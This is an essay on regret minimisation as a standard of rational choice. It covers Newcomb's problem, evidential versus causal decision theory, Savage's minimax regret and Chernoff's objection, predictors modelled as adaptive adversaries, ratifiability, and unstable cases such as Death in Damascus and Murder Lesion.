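# Regret minimisation as a standard of rational choice when the choice may be predicted

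## Predictors, expected utility and regret: the background

Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational. Its usual answer is that a rational agent maximises expected utility. For each option, she weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and she takes the option with the highest total. Learning theorists, who study agents that choose repeatedly and adjust to what happens, often apply a different test. They compare what an agent got with what the best alternative would have given. The difference is the agent's regret, and the agent passes if it is small.

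In most settings the two tests more or less agree, but they can disagree when the environment contains a predictor, meaning any part of the environment whose forecast of the agent's choice affects the agent's payoffs. Predictors can be ordinary people. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) notes that human drivers already bully cautious self-driving cars. Drivers who know that such a car rarely takes risks may cut it off more often, so the payoff of careful driving depends partly on the car's reputation for it. The standard example is more artificial, but it isolates the difficulty.

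### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to one-box. Its forecasts are correct for 99% of people who one-box and 99% of people who two-box. The agent knows all of this, and for simplicity she values money in proportion to its amount.

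| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever the predictor has predicted, so it dominates one-boxing. Yet almost everyone who one-boxes gets $1,000,000, while almost everyone who two-boxes gets $1,000.

### Two formulas for expected utility

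Evidential decision theory recommends the act on whose performance the expected outcome is best. Write S₁, S₂ and so on for the possible states of the world, P(Sᵢ | A) for the probability of a state given that the agent performs act A, and u for the value of the outcome. The evidential expected utility of A is then

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) · u(A, Sᵢ).

In Newcomb's problem the states are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", and their probabilities swing with the act:

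V(one-boxing) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The predictor does not have to be nearly this good. With these stakes one-boxing comes out ahead at any accuracy above 50.05%.

Causal decision theorists object that the formula confuses evidence with influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but it does nothing to bring the next result about. They want the act with the best expected consequences, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Of the several ways to write this down, David Lewis's is among the simplest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* sets it beside its rivals. Lewis starts from dependency hypotheses. Each is a full specification of how the outcomes the agent cares about depend causally on her acts.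 If K₁, K₂ and so on are the dependency hypotheses she considers possible, the causal expected utility of A is

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) · u(A, Kᵢ).

The probabilities here do not vary with the act. In Newcomb's problem two hypotheses matter. If the box is full, one-boxing would yield $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000; if it is empty, they would yield nothing and $1,000. Let q be the agent's probability that the box is full:

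U(one-boxing) = q × $1,000,000

U(two-boxing) = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more at every value of q, so a causal decision theorist can choose without knowing how likely the million is.

Philosophers have argued over the two verdicts for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus. One-boxers argue that the agent's only goal is to be rich, and the people who one-box end up rich. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the two-boxers' reply that business-class passengers are also richer than those in economy, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. On this view, the successful one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer had she taken both boxes. The chapter adds a thought experiment in which a friend who wants the agent to do well has seen inside the opaque box. The friend will advise taking both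 boxes whatever she saw, so the agent already knows the advice of someone better informed than herself.

Evidential decision theory also has an awkward consequence if the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the boxes before the choice. Once the agent knows the contents, her act is no longer evidence about them, so she will take both boxes. But someone who is going to take both boxes can expect only about $11,000, so she should pay even $100,000 to stay ignorant. That looks strange as rational advice, though a committed one-boxer may answer that the price is fair.

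According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists may accept that a rational person who sees the problem coming should cultivate a disposition to one-box, while still holding that one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. On this view, one can evaluate the act separately from the rule or disposition that produced it, and regret can apply to either.

### Regret as a standard

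An agent's regret is the amount by which her total reward falls short of what the best alternative would have given her:

Regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

Here aₜ is the act she chose in round t, and rₜ(a) is the reward act a would have given in that round. For a single choice, each sum has one term. The rewards for acts she did not take are counterfactual, so the formula is clear only to the extent that those rewards are clearly defined.

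Regret minimisation appeals partly because it requires no prior probabilities. To compute an expected utility, an agent needs a probability for each possibility, and she may have no good grounds for choosing one. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two levers. She knows only that the first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change from round to round, possibly because an adversary sets them. An expected-utility maximiser must first choose a prior over these possibilities, and while a uniform prior favours the second lever, other priors favour the first. The minimax regret rule needs no prior because it ranks options by the largest regret each might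 bring, and in repeated choice there are algorithms whose average regret shrinks towards zero. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) stresses that strong bounds of this sort do not require the payoffs to be generated by chance and hold even if an adversary picks them.

The other attraction of regret is that it can be checked against results. One unlucky outcome does not refute a prior, but anyone can calculate regret from the record, provided the record shows what the other acts would have yielded. In Newcomb's problem an observer can find this out by opening the boxes afterwards, but it is not obvious that the information will always be available. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that the usual theory of repeated choice takes counterfactual rewards as part of the problem, and they build a theory that does without them.

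Aryal and colleagues treat maximising reward and minimising regret as equivalent, which is correct for their benchmark. They measure regret as the shortfall from the expected reward of the optimal policy, where a policy is a rule that fixes which act, or which probabilities over acts, the agent uses in each situation. That benchmark doesn't depend on what the agent does, so each extra dollar of reward reduces regret by a dollar. The benchmark in the formula above can change with the agent's behaviour, because it depends on what the other acts would have paid, and a predictor may set those payoffs according to what it expects the agent to do.

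In Newcomb's problem, regret depends heavily on whether the forecast is held fixed when one imagines the agent choosing differently. If it is, the contents of the box are fixed too. A one-boxer who finds the million could have had $1,001,000, and one who finds nothing could have had $1,000, so her regret is $1,000 either way, while a two-boxer's is zero. Yet one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. If the forecast is instead allowed to vary with the choice, with the predictor's usual accuracy, the two-boxer receives on average $979,000 less than she would have by one-boxing.

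### How the predictor predicts

The story does not say how the predictor reaches its 99%, and the method changes what the agent can do about it.

A predictor might extrapolate from the agent's past choices, which makes it a kind of adaptive adversary in learning theory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, write the agent's loss in round t as a function of every act up to and including that round, fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ). An oblivious adversary fixes losses that depend only on the current act, and some adversaries in between remember only the last few acts. If a predictor fills the opaque box whenever the agent one-boxed the day before, one-boxing today costs $1,000 and causes a gain of $1,000,000 tomorrow. A causal decision theorist who cares about tomorrow will therefore one-box every day until the last, and then take both boxes.

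Most of the philosophical puzzle disappears in this case, but the regret formula becomes harder to interpret. It scores each alternative by what that act would have yielded in each round after the agent's actual history, as though she could have secretly played that act while the adversary kept reacting to her actual choices. As Arora and colleagues remark, this situation is not feasible, and it is unclear why anyone should use it as a baseline.

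A more penetrating predictor reads the agent's policy. It knows the probabilities with which she will act but not which act will come up. Bell and colleagues define a class of decision problems on this pattern, in which rewards depend on the act and also directly on the policy. Aryal and colleagues give a version with an imperfect predictor. If the agent one-boxes with probability p and the predictor has accuracy α, it forecasts one-boxing with probability

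p(2α − 1) + (1 − α).

At 99% accuracy this is 0.98p + 0.01. With the payoffs in the table, the agent's expected reward is $11,000 + $979,000 × p, which is highest when she one-boxes for certain. Aryal and colleagues use smaller stakes, $1 in the clear box and $10 in the opaque one, for which one-boxing is the best policy when accuracy exceeds 55%.

Now suppose the agent decides by tossing a fair coin. The policy-reading predictor fills the box half the time, independently of how her coin lands. She averages $500,000 when the coin has her take one box and $501,000 when it has her take both. The predictor is right about her act only half the time, however well it reads her policy.

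Other predictors foresee the act itself, even when it depends on random bits. Bell and colleagues observe that most versions of Newcomb's problem have a predictor like this, which forecasts the act with some fixed accuracy and can anticipate any method of randomising the agent has. With such a predictor, the coin-tosser averages $990,000 when the coin tells her to one-box and $11,000 when it tells her to two-box. Her overall average is $500,500, the same as with the policy-reader. But someone comparing the two acts in her records would find two-boxing ahead by $1,000 with the policy-reader and one-boxing ahead by $979,000 with the act-predictor.

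In some games the overall average differs as well. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent whose opponent knows only her policy can break even on average by playing each move with equal probability. If the opponent foresees her actual move, she loses nearly every round, and mixing does not help. There is a rough parallel in the study of online algorithms, which must answer each request before seeing the next. Boyar, Ellen and Larsen (2020), in *Randomized Distributed Online Algorithms Against Adaptive Offline Adversaries*, recall a decades-old result that for any performance guarantee a randomised algorithm can achieve against the strongest adversary usually considered in that field, some deterministic algorithm can achieve it too. The parallel is rough because that adversary sees random choices only after the algorithm has made them.

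Oesterheld and colleagues list what a predictor would have to know to foresee a computer program's random choices: the source code, the exact state of the machine that supplies its pseudo-random numbers, and the exact content of any unpredictable input, such as a video stream or a hardware random number generator. They accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise in ways a predictor can't foresee in practice, but they are uneasy about a theory of rational choice that works only because of this. Bell and colleagues think the policy-reader, which knows the agent's probabilities but not its draws, is more realistic for AI, since an outsider could work out a program's probabilities from its source code. Nozick's original puzzle deals with randomising by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to toss a coin.

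Causal decision theorists see no problem with the two-boxer who has zero regret and $11,000, because she made the best of the boxes in front of her. Evidential decision theorists will say that she did perfectly by the wrong standard. Newcomb's problem alone is therefore unlikely to settle how good a standard regret is. We have to ask more generally whether an agent can do perfectly by the regret standard and still choose badly, or fail it and still choose well.

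## Minimising regret in a single choice

Regret is easiest to examine in a choice that the agent makes only once. The best-known rule for such choices is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage introduced in 1951. The agent lists the states of the world she considers possible and works out each act's regret in each state, which is its shortfall from the best payoff available there. She finds the largest regret that each act could bring, and takes the act for which that figure is smallest. In symbols, she picks the act A that minimises

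maxₛ [maxₐ u(a, s) − u(A, s)].

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage calls the quantity "loss" rather than "regret", because "regret" sounded emotional to him and suggested that the agent always finds out what she missed.

### The case for the rule

The natural alternative is maximin, which selects the act whose worst payoff is highest. Savage's argument against it concerns a person who is about to use a ladder and suspects it may be defective. He can use it or throw it away and buy another. The regrets are in brackets.

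| | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a new one | −1 (0) | −1 (2) |
| Use it | −10 (9) | 1 (0) |

If he has to choose without testing the old ladder, he should buy a new one under both rules. The rules differ once he can test it. Suppose a free test gives the right answer 95% of the time. If he relies on it and the old ladder is defective, his expected payoff is −1.45. This is worse than the −1 he gets from buying a new ladder, so under maximin he should buy one whatever the test shows. Savage thought this absurd. Under minimax regret he should rely on the test, because doing so brings an expected regret of 0.45 if the old ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound, while buying a new one brings a regret of 2 if the old one is sound. This advantage may not hold in every problem. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, notes that Parmigiani later accused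 minimax regret of the same flaw.

The economist Charles Manski has used minimax regret to study how doctors and planners should choose treatments. In *Econometrics For Decision Making*, Manski (2019) defends the rule on the practical ground that, when a trial assigns similar numbers of patients to each treatment, it comes close to choosing whichever treatment did better on average, whereas maximin ignores the trial data. He also gives a conceptual reason, which is that maximum regret measures how far an act can fall short of the best one because the agent doesn't know the true state. If an act's maximum regret is small, the act is close to the best one whatever the true state is.

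The two levers described earlier pay out with probabilities of 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8. The agent's maximum regret is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 if she chooses the first and 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 if she chooses the second, so she takes the second. If these were success rates for two medical treatments, a planner could also divide the patients between them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the formula, which here assigns 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 62.5% of patients to the second treatment and the rest to the first. This division balances the two possible errors and lowers the maximum regret from 0.3 to about 0.19. Maximin would still give everyone the second treatment. A single agent can get the same effect by randomising, which Savage allowed.

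Savage defended the rule by imagining an argument with someone who recommends a different act because of long experience or a tip from his broker. The agent can reply that everyone can see the most she could lose with her act, and that she could lose many times as much with the other. This reply is persuasive only when the maximum regret is small compared with what is at stake. Savage's counterexample was an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Under minimax regret, the agent should toss a fair coin to decide whether to accept, although Savage expected his readers to think the bet against obsolescence a very sound investment. In the preface to the 1972 edition, he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

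### Expected regret and expected utility

An agent who does have probabilities can minimise expected regret instead. Write m(s) for the best payoff available in state s, and r(A, s) for the regret of act A in that state. By definition,

u(A, s) = m(s) − r(A, s).

Multiply both sides by the probability of s given A and add up over all the states:

Σₛ P(s | A) · u(A, s) = Σₛ P(s | A) · m(s) − Σₛ P(s | A) · r(A, s).

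The left-hand side is the evidential expected utility of A. It equals the expected best payoff minus the expected regret.

If the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act, the expected best payoff is the same for every act. The act with the lowest expected regret therefore also has the highest expected utility, and the gap between any two acts is the same on both measures. If the ladder has a 20% chance of being defective, the expected best payoff is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Buying a new ladder has an expected regret of 1.6 and an expected utility of −1, while using the old one has an expected regret of 1.8 and an expected utility of −1.2.

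The same proof works for causal expected utility, in which the probabilities never vary with the act. A causal decision theorist who uses dependency hypotheses as her states will therefore always choose the same way whether she minimises expected regret or maximises expected utility. Evidential decision theorists have no such guarantee, because their probabilities may vary with the act.

### Newcomb's problem under two descriptions

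In Newcomb's problem they do shift. Take "full" and "empty" as the states and keep the predictor's accuracy at 99%.

| | Regret if full | Regret if empty | Expected best payoff | Expected regret | Evidential expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000 | $1,000 | $991,000 | $1,000 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxing | $0 | $0 | $11,000 | $0 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing has both lower expected regret and lower maximum regret. The identity still holds in each row, but the expected best payoff is now $980,000 higher for one-boxing. The evidential case for one-boxing rests entirely on this difference, which is not included in regret.

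Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, give this description of the problem alongside another, in which the states are "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". The four outcomes are the same, but they fall into different columns. One-boxing pays $1,000,000 if the prediction is right and nothing if it is wrong. Two-boxing pays $1,000 if the prediction is right and $1,001,000 if it is wrong.

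| | Regret if right | Regret if wrong | Expected best payoff | Expected regret | Evidential expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $0 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,010 | $10,010 | $990,000 |
| Two-boxing | $999,000 | $0 | $1,000,010 | $989,010 | $11,000 |

The prediction has a 99% chance of being right whichever act she chooses, so the expected best payoff is constant and expected regret now favours one-boxing by $979,000. Minimax regret still favours two-boxing, whose maximum regret is $999,000, compared with $1,001,000 for one-boxing. It would do so even with a far better predictor, because it ignores the probability of error. But if the agent became certain that the predictor never errs and removed "wrong" from her list of states, the rule would favour one-boxing. If she may randomise, and the predictor can foresee the outcome of her random device, the rule requires her to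 one-box with a probability of 49.95%. This advice is not very good for someone who knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, but Savage's rule is meant for agents who lack such knowledge.

Evidential expected utility is the same in both tables because it adds up the same outcomes with the same probabilities, however the agent groups them. Regret compares an act's outcome with the others in its column, so it changes when the columns change. The agent must therefore choose the states before she can calculate any regret, and the definition of regret does not determine which to choose. Requiring states whose probabilities do not depend on her act, where the identity is most useful, does not settle the matter, because each side can claim to meet that requirement. The probability that the prediction is right is the same given either act, and the contents of the box are causally independent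 of both.

The causal decision theorist has a reason for preferring the columns "full" and "empty". Suppose the agent two-boxes and the prediction is right, so the opaque box is empty. The second table gives her a regret of $999,000, because one-boxing pays $1,000,000 when the prediction is right. But she could not have got that million, because the box was already empty. If she had one-boxed, the prediction would have been wrong and she would have got nothing. Her choice causally affects whether the prediction is right, but not what is in the box. A column should hold fixed what she cannot affect, so that the acts in it are ones she could have chosen in the same situation. In a letter to David Lewis, Stalnaker (1980) agrees that a two-boxer who had one-boxed could reasonably have bet on finding the million. He sees no reason for her to wish she had one-boxed, because that would have changed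 only the fair betting odds, not the facts.

The argument probably won't persuade evidential decision theorists. It shows that the second table misrepresents what the agent could have brought about, but they never thought this was what mattered. Framing the choice in terms of regret only restates the old disagreement about evidence and influence. Not all two-boxers argue from the fact that two-boxing pays more in every causally independent state. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the general principle behind that argument and defend two-boxing on other grounds.

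Even someone who accepts the causal reason must know the causal structure to apply it. Schmidtz and Wright's example is a person deciding whether to smoke. Smoking is correlated with cancer, but suppose she takes seriously the statistician Ronald Fisher's hypothesis that a gene causes both. Let K be the pleasure of smoking and M the much larger value of avoiding cancer. If her states are "I will get cancer" and "I won't", smoking is better by K in both states and has no regret. But those states are legitimate only if Fisher was right. Suppose her states are instead "smoking causes cancer" and "smoking does not cause cancer", which her act clearly does not affect. Then abstaining has a maximum regret of K and smoking has a maximum regret of M − K, so minimax regret tells her to abstain. Schmidtz and Wright treat Newcomb's problem similarly. They would take both boxes if they knew that their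 choice had no influence on the contents, and only the opaque box if they could not rule out such an influence.

### Options that nobody takes

Regret also depends on which acts are available, including acts the agent will not choose. The statistician Herman Chernoff made this objection in 1954. Suppose two acts have the following payoffs, with regrets in brackets.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Maximum regret |
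|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0) | 0 (5) | 5 |
| B | 4 (6) | 5 (0) | 6 |

Minimax regret picks A. Now add a third act, C, which pays 0 in state 1 and 12 in state 2.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 (0) | 0 (12) | 12 |
| B | 4 (6) | 5 (7) | 7 |
| C | 0 (10) | 12 (0) | 10 |

The rule now picks B, although A and B are unchanged and the agent does not take C. Savage compares her to a customer who tells the butcher that, since he has geese, she will take a duck instead of a chicken. The agent violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that an unchosen option must not affect the choice among the others.

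This example works only if the agent cannot randomise. If she can, she will mix A with B in the first case and A with C in the second, so she no longer ignores C. But Savage shows that randomising does not remove the problem in general. Suppose three acts pay (10, 0), (7, 7) and (0, 10) in the two states. Under the rule, she chooses (7, 7) for certain, with a maximum regret of 3. If a fourth act paying (15, −20) becomes available, she instead tosses a fair coin between (10, 0) and (7, 7), even though she has no chance of taking the fourth act.

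*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) describes such failures as very widespread under minimax regret. Because of these failures, no single ranking of acts from best to worst can describe a regret minimiser's choices. In an example from *Choice Structures in Games* (2023), a player is indifferent between three of her four actions, but when one of the three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the other two to the other.

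The objection does not apply to expected regret as long as the probabilities of the states do not depend on the act. A new option may raise the best payoff in some state, but this adds the same amount to the expected regret of every existing act. In Newcomb's problem, with "full" and "empty" as the states and evidential probabilities, the amounts differ. Suppose the agent may, instead of taking any boxes, accept a ticket that pays $3,000 if the opaque box is empty and nothing if it is full. People who take the ticket find the box full half the time, so their expected regret is over $500,000. The ticket raises the best payoff when the box is empty from $1,000 to $3,000. One-boxers rarely face an empty box, so their expected regret rises only from $1,000 to $1,020. Two-boxers nearly always face an empty box, so theirs rises from $0 to $1,980. The ticket therefore reverses the ranking of one-boxing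 and two-boxing, even though nobody should want it. The ranking does not change for a causal decision theorist, since her probability that the box is full is the same for both acts.

Defenders of minimax regret reply first that options like C are relevant. C is the best act in state 2, so adding it lets the agent do much better there than she could before. Adding an option that is not strictly best in any state cannot change the ranking of the others, because it leaves their regrets unchanged. As *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out, minimax regret is therefore incompatible with the decoy effect, in which people come to favour an option after seeing another that is plainly worse than it. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes this weaker form of independence among its axioms for a version of the rule. Chernoff would presumably answer that the agent may learn from C what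 she could have had, but she learns nothing from it about how A compares with B.

Savage replied that minimax regret is a rule of thumb for cases where the agent cannot say which act is best, and agreed that it would be absurd to say that the rule finds the best act. Someone whose choices never show such reversals has in effect ranked all the acts. If her ranking also respects the sure-thing principle, which rules out dominated choices, she has more or less committed herself to probabilities. Chernoff's demand is therefore hard to meet for an agent who turned to the rule because she had no probabilities. Savage also thought that reversals were natural when a group has to compromise. A banquet committee about to settle on chicken might well agree on duck after hearing that goose is also available.

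Manski rejects the demand for independence, noting that Chernoff reported a strong feeling that a reasonable rule should satisfy it but gave no argument. *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski 2008) considers a farmer deciding what to plant. The farmer wants a good profit from the crops he can grow, and has no reason to care whether his choice is consistent with what he would have done if the seed merchant had stocked something else. A rule would be objectionable if it led him to choose badly from the options he has. Manski thinks the only principle for choice without probabilities that deserves universal acceptance is never to choose a weakly dominated act, meaning one that some alternative equals or beats in every state and beats in at least one. When minimax regret picks out a single act, that act is never weakly dominated.

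This seems a good reply for the farmer, whose choice of crop does not affect the weather or the market. It helps less with a predictor, because dominance, like regret, depends on how the states are defined. If the states are "full" and "empty", one-boxing is dominated and Manski's principle forbids it, but if they are "right" and "wrong", neither act dominates the other and the principle permits both.

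## Choices one can foresee regretting

Regret in the last two sections was a comparison of payoffs, so an agent could have a great deal of it without ever knowing. Philosophers have also proposed a standard based on something closer to everyday regret, in which an agent comes to believe that she should have chosen differently. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls it Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf, who sang that she regretted nothing. Under this maxim, someone who can foresee regretting her decision is not fully rational. The maxim allows regrets that come from bad luck, because nobody can foresee them.

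### Piaf's maxim and the two decision theories

Arntzenius makes part of the maxim precise in a principle he calls Desire Reflection. Write D₁(A) for how desirable the agent finds act A now, and D₂(A) for how desirable she will find it later. The principle requires that

D₁(A) = E₁[D₂(A)],

where E₁ is her present expectation. His argument needs only a weaker version, which covers changes that come purely from learning new evidence. His defence resembles the two-boxers' story of the friend who has seen inside the opaque box. The agent should take advice from a friend who started with her beliefs and values and has since learned more, and her better-informed future self is in the same position as that friend.

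Evidential decision theory violates the principle in Newcomb's problem. In Arntzenius's version, the clear box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. The theory recommends one-boxing, which has an evidential expected utility of 9, over two-boxing, which has 2. Mary types her choice into a computer and sees the contents of the boxes before anyone carries it out. By then she is no longer quite certain what she typed, so she can still ask which choice would be better. Once she knows the contents, she will prefer two-boxing whatever they are, and she knows this while she is typing.

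Let q be her present probability that the box is full. On average, she expects to value one-boxing at 10q and two-boxing at 10q + 1 after she looks inside. For these to match her present values of 9 and 2, q would have to be both 0.9 and 0.1. The mismatch arises because she uses conditional probabilities. Her probability that the box is full, given that she one-boxes, is 0.9 now. After she looks inside, it will be 1 or 0, with an expected value of q.

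A causal decision theorist avoids this because she weights each dependency hypothesis by its unconditional probability. New evidence may raise or lower that probability, but she expects no change on average. Each act's payoff under each hypothesis stays the same, so the value she expects an act to have later equals its present value. The proof assumes that each hypothesis is detailed enough to determine either the outcome of an act or the chances of its possible outcomes.

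A committed one-boxer can reply that her future self's advice is good for people who already know the contents, but that those who follow it in advance usually end up with $1. Another of Arntzenius's examples should trouble her more, because followers of evidential decision theory lose money in it. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Mary can bet on the Yankees, to win $1 or lose $2, or on the Red Sox, to win $2 or lose $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she hears that she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. As a follower of evidential decision theory, she therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and loses an average of 70 cents a game. A causal decision theorist who has no opinion yet about which bet she will place ignores the announcement, bets on the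 Yankees and makes an average of 70 cents a game.

This shows that evidential decision theorists can lose money by violating Desire Reflection. But the example fits poorly with the story about the friend, because Mary bets well until she becomes better informed.

### Regret at the moment of choice

Mary's regret in Newcomb's problem depends on seeing the boxes. Pruss (2025), in *An immediate regret principle*, considers regret that depends only on learning what one has decided. On his principle, a decision is irrational if learning that one has made it immediately makes it rational to regret not having made another. He uses this to argue for two-boxing. Someone who has just decided to one-box can see $1,000 that she is about to leave behind, while someone who has decided to take both boxes has nothing to regret.

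Pruss's argument assumes that the agent judges her options causally. When an evidential decision theorist learns that she will one-box, her conditional probabilities don't change. She still prefers one-boxing, so by her own standard she has no regret. The argument will therefore appeal mostly to people who already think that the agent should treat the contents of the boxes as fixed.

The causal version of the idea has a standard name. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is certain of making it. The term is Richard Jeffrey's, and Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, gives a causal definition. Write δA for the decision to perform A. The value of any act B, in light of that decision, is

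U(B | δA) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ | δA) · u(B, Kᵢ),

and A is ratifiable if U(A | δA) is at least as high as U(B | δA) for every alternative B. Someone who has decided to one-box is 99% sure that the opaque box is full. She values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Two-boxing is.

Ratifiability is a condition on what the agent believes when she chooses, whereas the regret discussed in the earlier sections, including minimax regret, compares payoffs. The two are related because, once she has decided, she evaluates every act with the same probabilities, so a ratifiable choice is one with the lowest expected regret by those probabilities. That lowest expected regret may still be high, and a person who accepts a good bet and loses it may have a large regret although her choice was ratifiable. Another of Pruss's examples shows that an agent can also make an unratifiable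 choice and have no regret in terms of payoffs.

### When every option brings regret

In one example, an agent must take one of two opaque boxes, A or B. A predictor has put $1,000 in the box it expected her not to take. Suppose its forecasts are right 60% of the time. Once she decides on A, she thinks that A is worth $400 on average and B $600, and if she decides on B, she thinks the reverse, so neither choice is ratifiable. Yet in 40% of cases she finds the money in her box and could not have done better. Pruss points out that this is not science fiction, since many people can guess their friends' choices slightly better than chance.

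The best-known case of this kind is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory in 1978. A traveller meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. Death works from an appointment book, written weeks ago from reliable forecasts, and she will die if she is in the city it names. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) values survival at 10 and avoiding the journey at 1.

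| | Appointment in Damascus | Appointment in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Flee to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Suppose Death's forecasts are right 99% of the time. If she decides to stay, she values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at 8.9. If she decides to flee, she values fleeing at −0.9 and staying at 9.9. Under evidential decision theory, she should stay and avoid the journey, because 0.1 is more than −0.9. Causal decision theory yields no stable recommendation, because each act looks worse the more confident she becomes that she will perform it.

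Brian Skyrms modelled such deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent becomes more confident that she will do whatever currently looks better, revises her beliefs about the world to match, and evaluates her options again. If p is the traveller's probability that she will flee, her probability that the book names Aleppo is 0.98p + 0.01. Both acts are worth 4.5 when this probability is 45%, which happens when p is about 44.9%. She then has no reason to revise her beliefs further.

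She might also hand the decision to a random device that sends her to Aleppo with a probability of 44.9%. If Death can read the device's setting but cannot foresee the result, she survives about 49.5% of the time instead of 1%, and averages 4.5. This mixture is ratifiable. Even after the device has sent her to Aleppo, she has no reason to wish she had stayed, since she learns nothing about the book from the result. If Death can also foresee the result, she averages about −0.35 and will regret her act as soon as she sees the result.

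If Death reads only the setting, she would do slightly better than the ratifiable mixture by fleeing with a probability of 47.4%, which averages 4.51. Khan gives 47.4% as the point where deliberation settles, but with these payoffs the acts tie at 44.9%. At 47.4%, she would value staying at 4.75 and fleeing at 4.25, so she would wish she had decided to stay for certain.

In *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, Armendt (2019) mentions a variant by Paul Weirich in which Death finds out about any randomising and comes for the traveller wherever she is. Armendt also warns against "solving" a decision problem by giving the agent extra options. An agent who cannot randomise still has to do something, and a principle that forbids all her options does not help her choose between them.

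### Egan's cases and the dispute between Arntzenius and Joyce

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan used unstable cases like these to argue against causal decision theory. Joyce supplies numbers for one of them, Murder Lesion. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. Hitting him is worth 10, missing him is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands tremble. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and they always miss, while 10% of the others shoot and they always hit.

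The agent initially gives herself a 20% chance of having the lesion, so shooting has a causal expected utility of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But two-thirds of people who shoot have the lesion, so once she has decided to shoot, she values shooting at about −16.7 and wishes she had refrained. If she decides to refrain, her probability of having the lesion falls to about 5%, so she values shooting at 7.9 and wishes she had chosen it.

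Egan took causal decision theory to recommend shooting, which he thought clearly irrational. Armendt replies that the theory recommends this only while the agent believes she probably lacks the lesion. The intuition against shooting belongs to a later stage, when her inclination to shoot has given her reason to think she has the lesion. By then causal decision theory recommends refraining.

Joyce goes further and argues that, under the theory, the agent may not act on her first estimate. That would be like a blackjack player asking for another card before looking at her own face-down card. The agent's current preference for shooting is evidence about the lesion that she can use without giving anything up, and she should keep taking such evidence into account until her beliefs settle. They settle when she gives herself a 25% chance of having the lesion, at which point shooting and refraining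 are both worth 0.

Arntzenius describes deliberation in much the same way, but he and Joyce disagree about what the agent may do when it ends. Arntzenius thinks she should finish uncertain about which act she will perform. He calls this a mixed decision, meaning only that she gives each act a certain probability, not that she plans to toss a coin. She has no decision to regret because she never settles on one act. Decision theory then evaluates her probabilities instead of her acts, which Arntzenius himself finds odd. Joyce thinks she may shoot, refrain or toss a coin, even though she knows she will regret shooting if she shoots and refraining if she refrains.

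To defend this, Joyce distinguishes two versions of the no-regrets principle. The strong version forbids any act that the agent knows she will rank below some alternative once she has chosen it and is better informed. The weak version forbids such an act only if knowing this makes it look worse than an alternative before she chooses. Suppose an expert warns someone that she will bitterly regret eating a certain chilli pepper. She learns from the warning that the pepper is unbearably hot, so eating it already looks like a bad idea and both versions forbid it. Once the agent's beliefs in Murder Lesion have settled, she knows that she will regret shooting if she shoots, but shooting still looks as good as refraining, so only the strong version forbids it.

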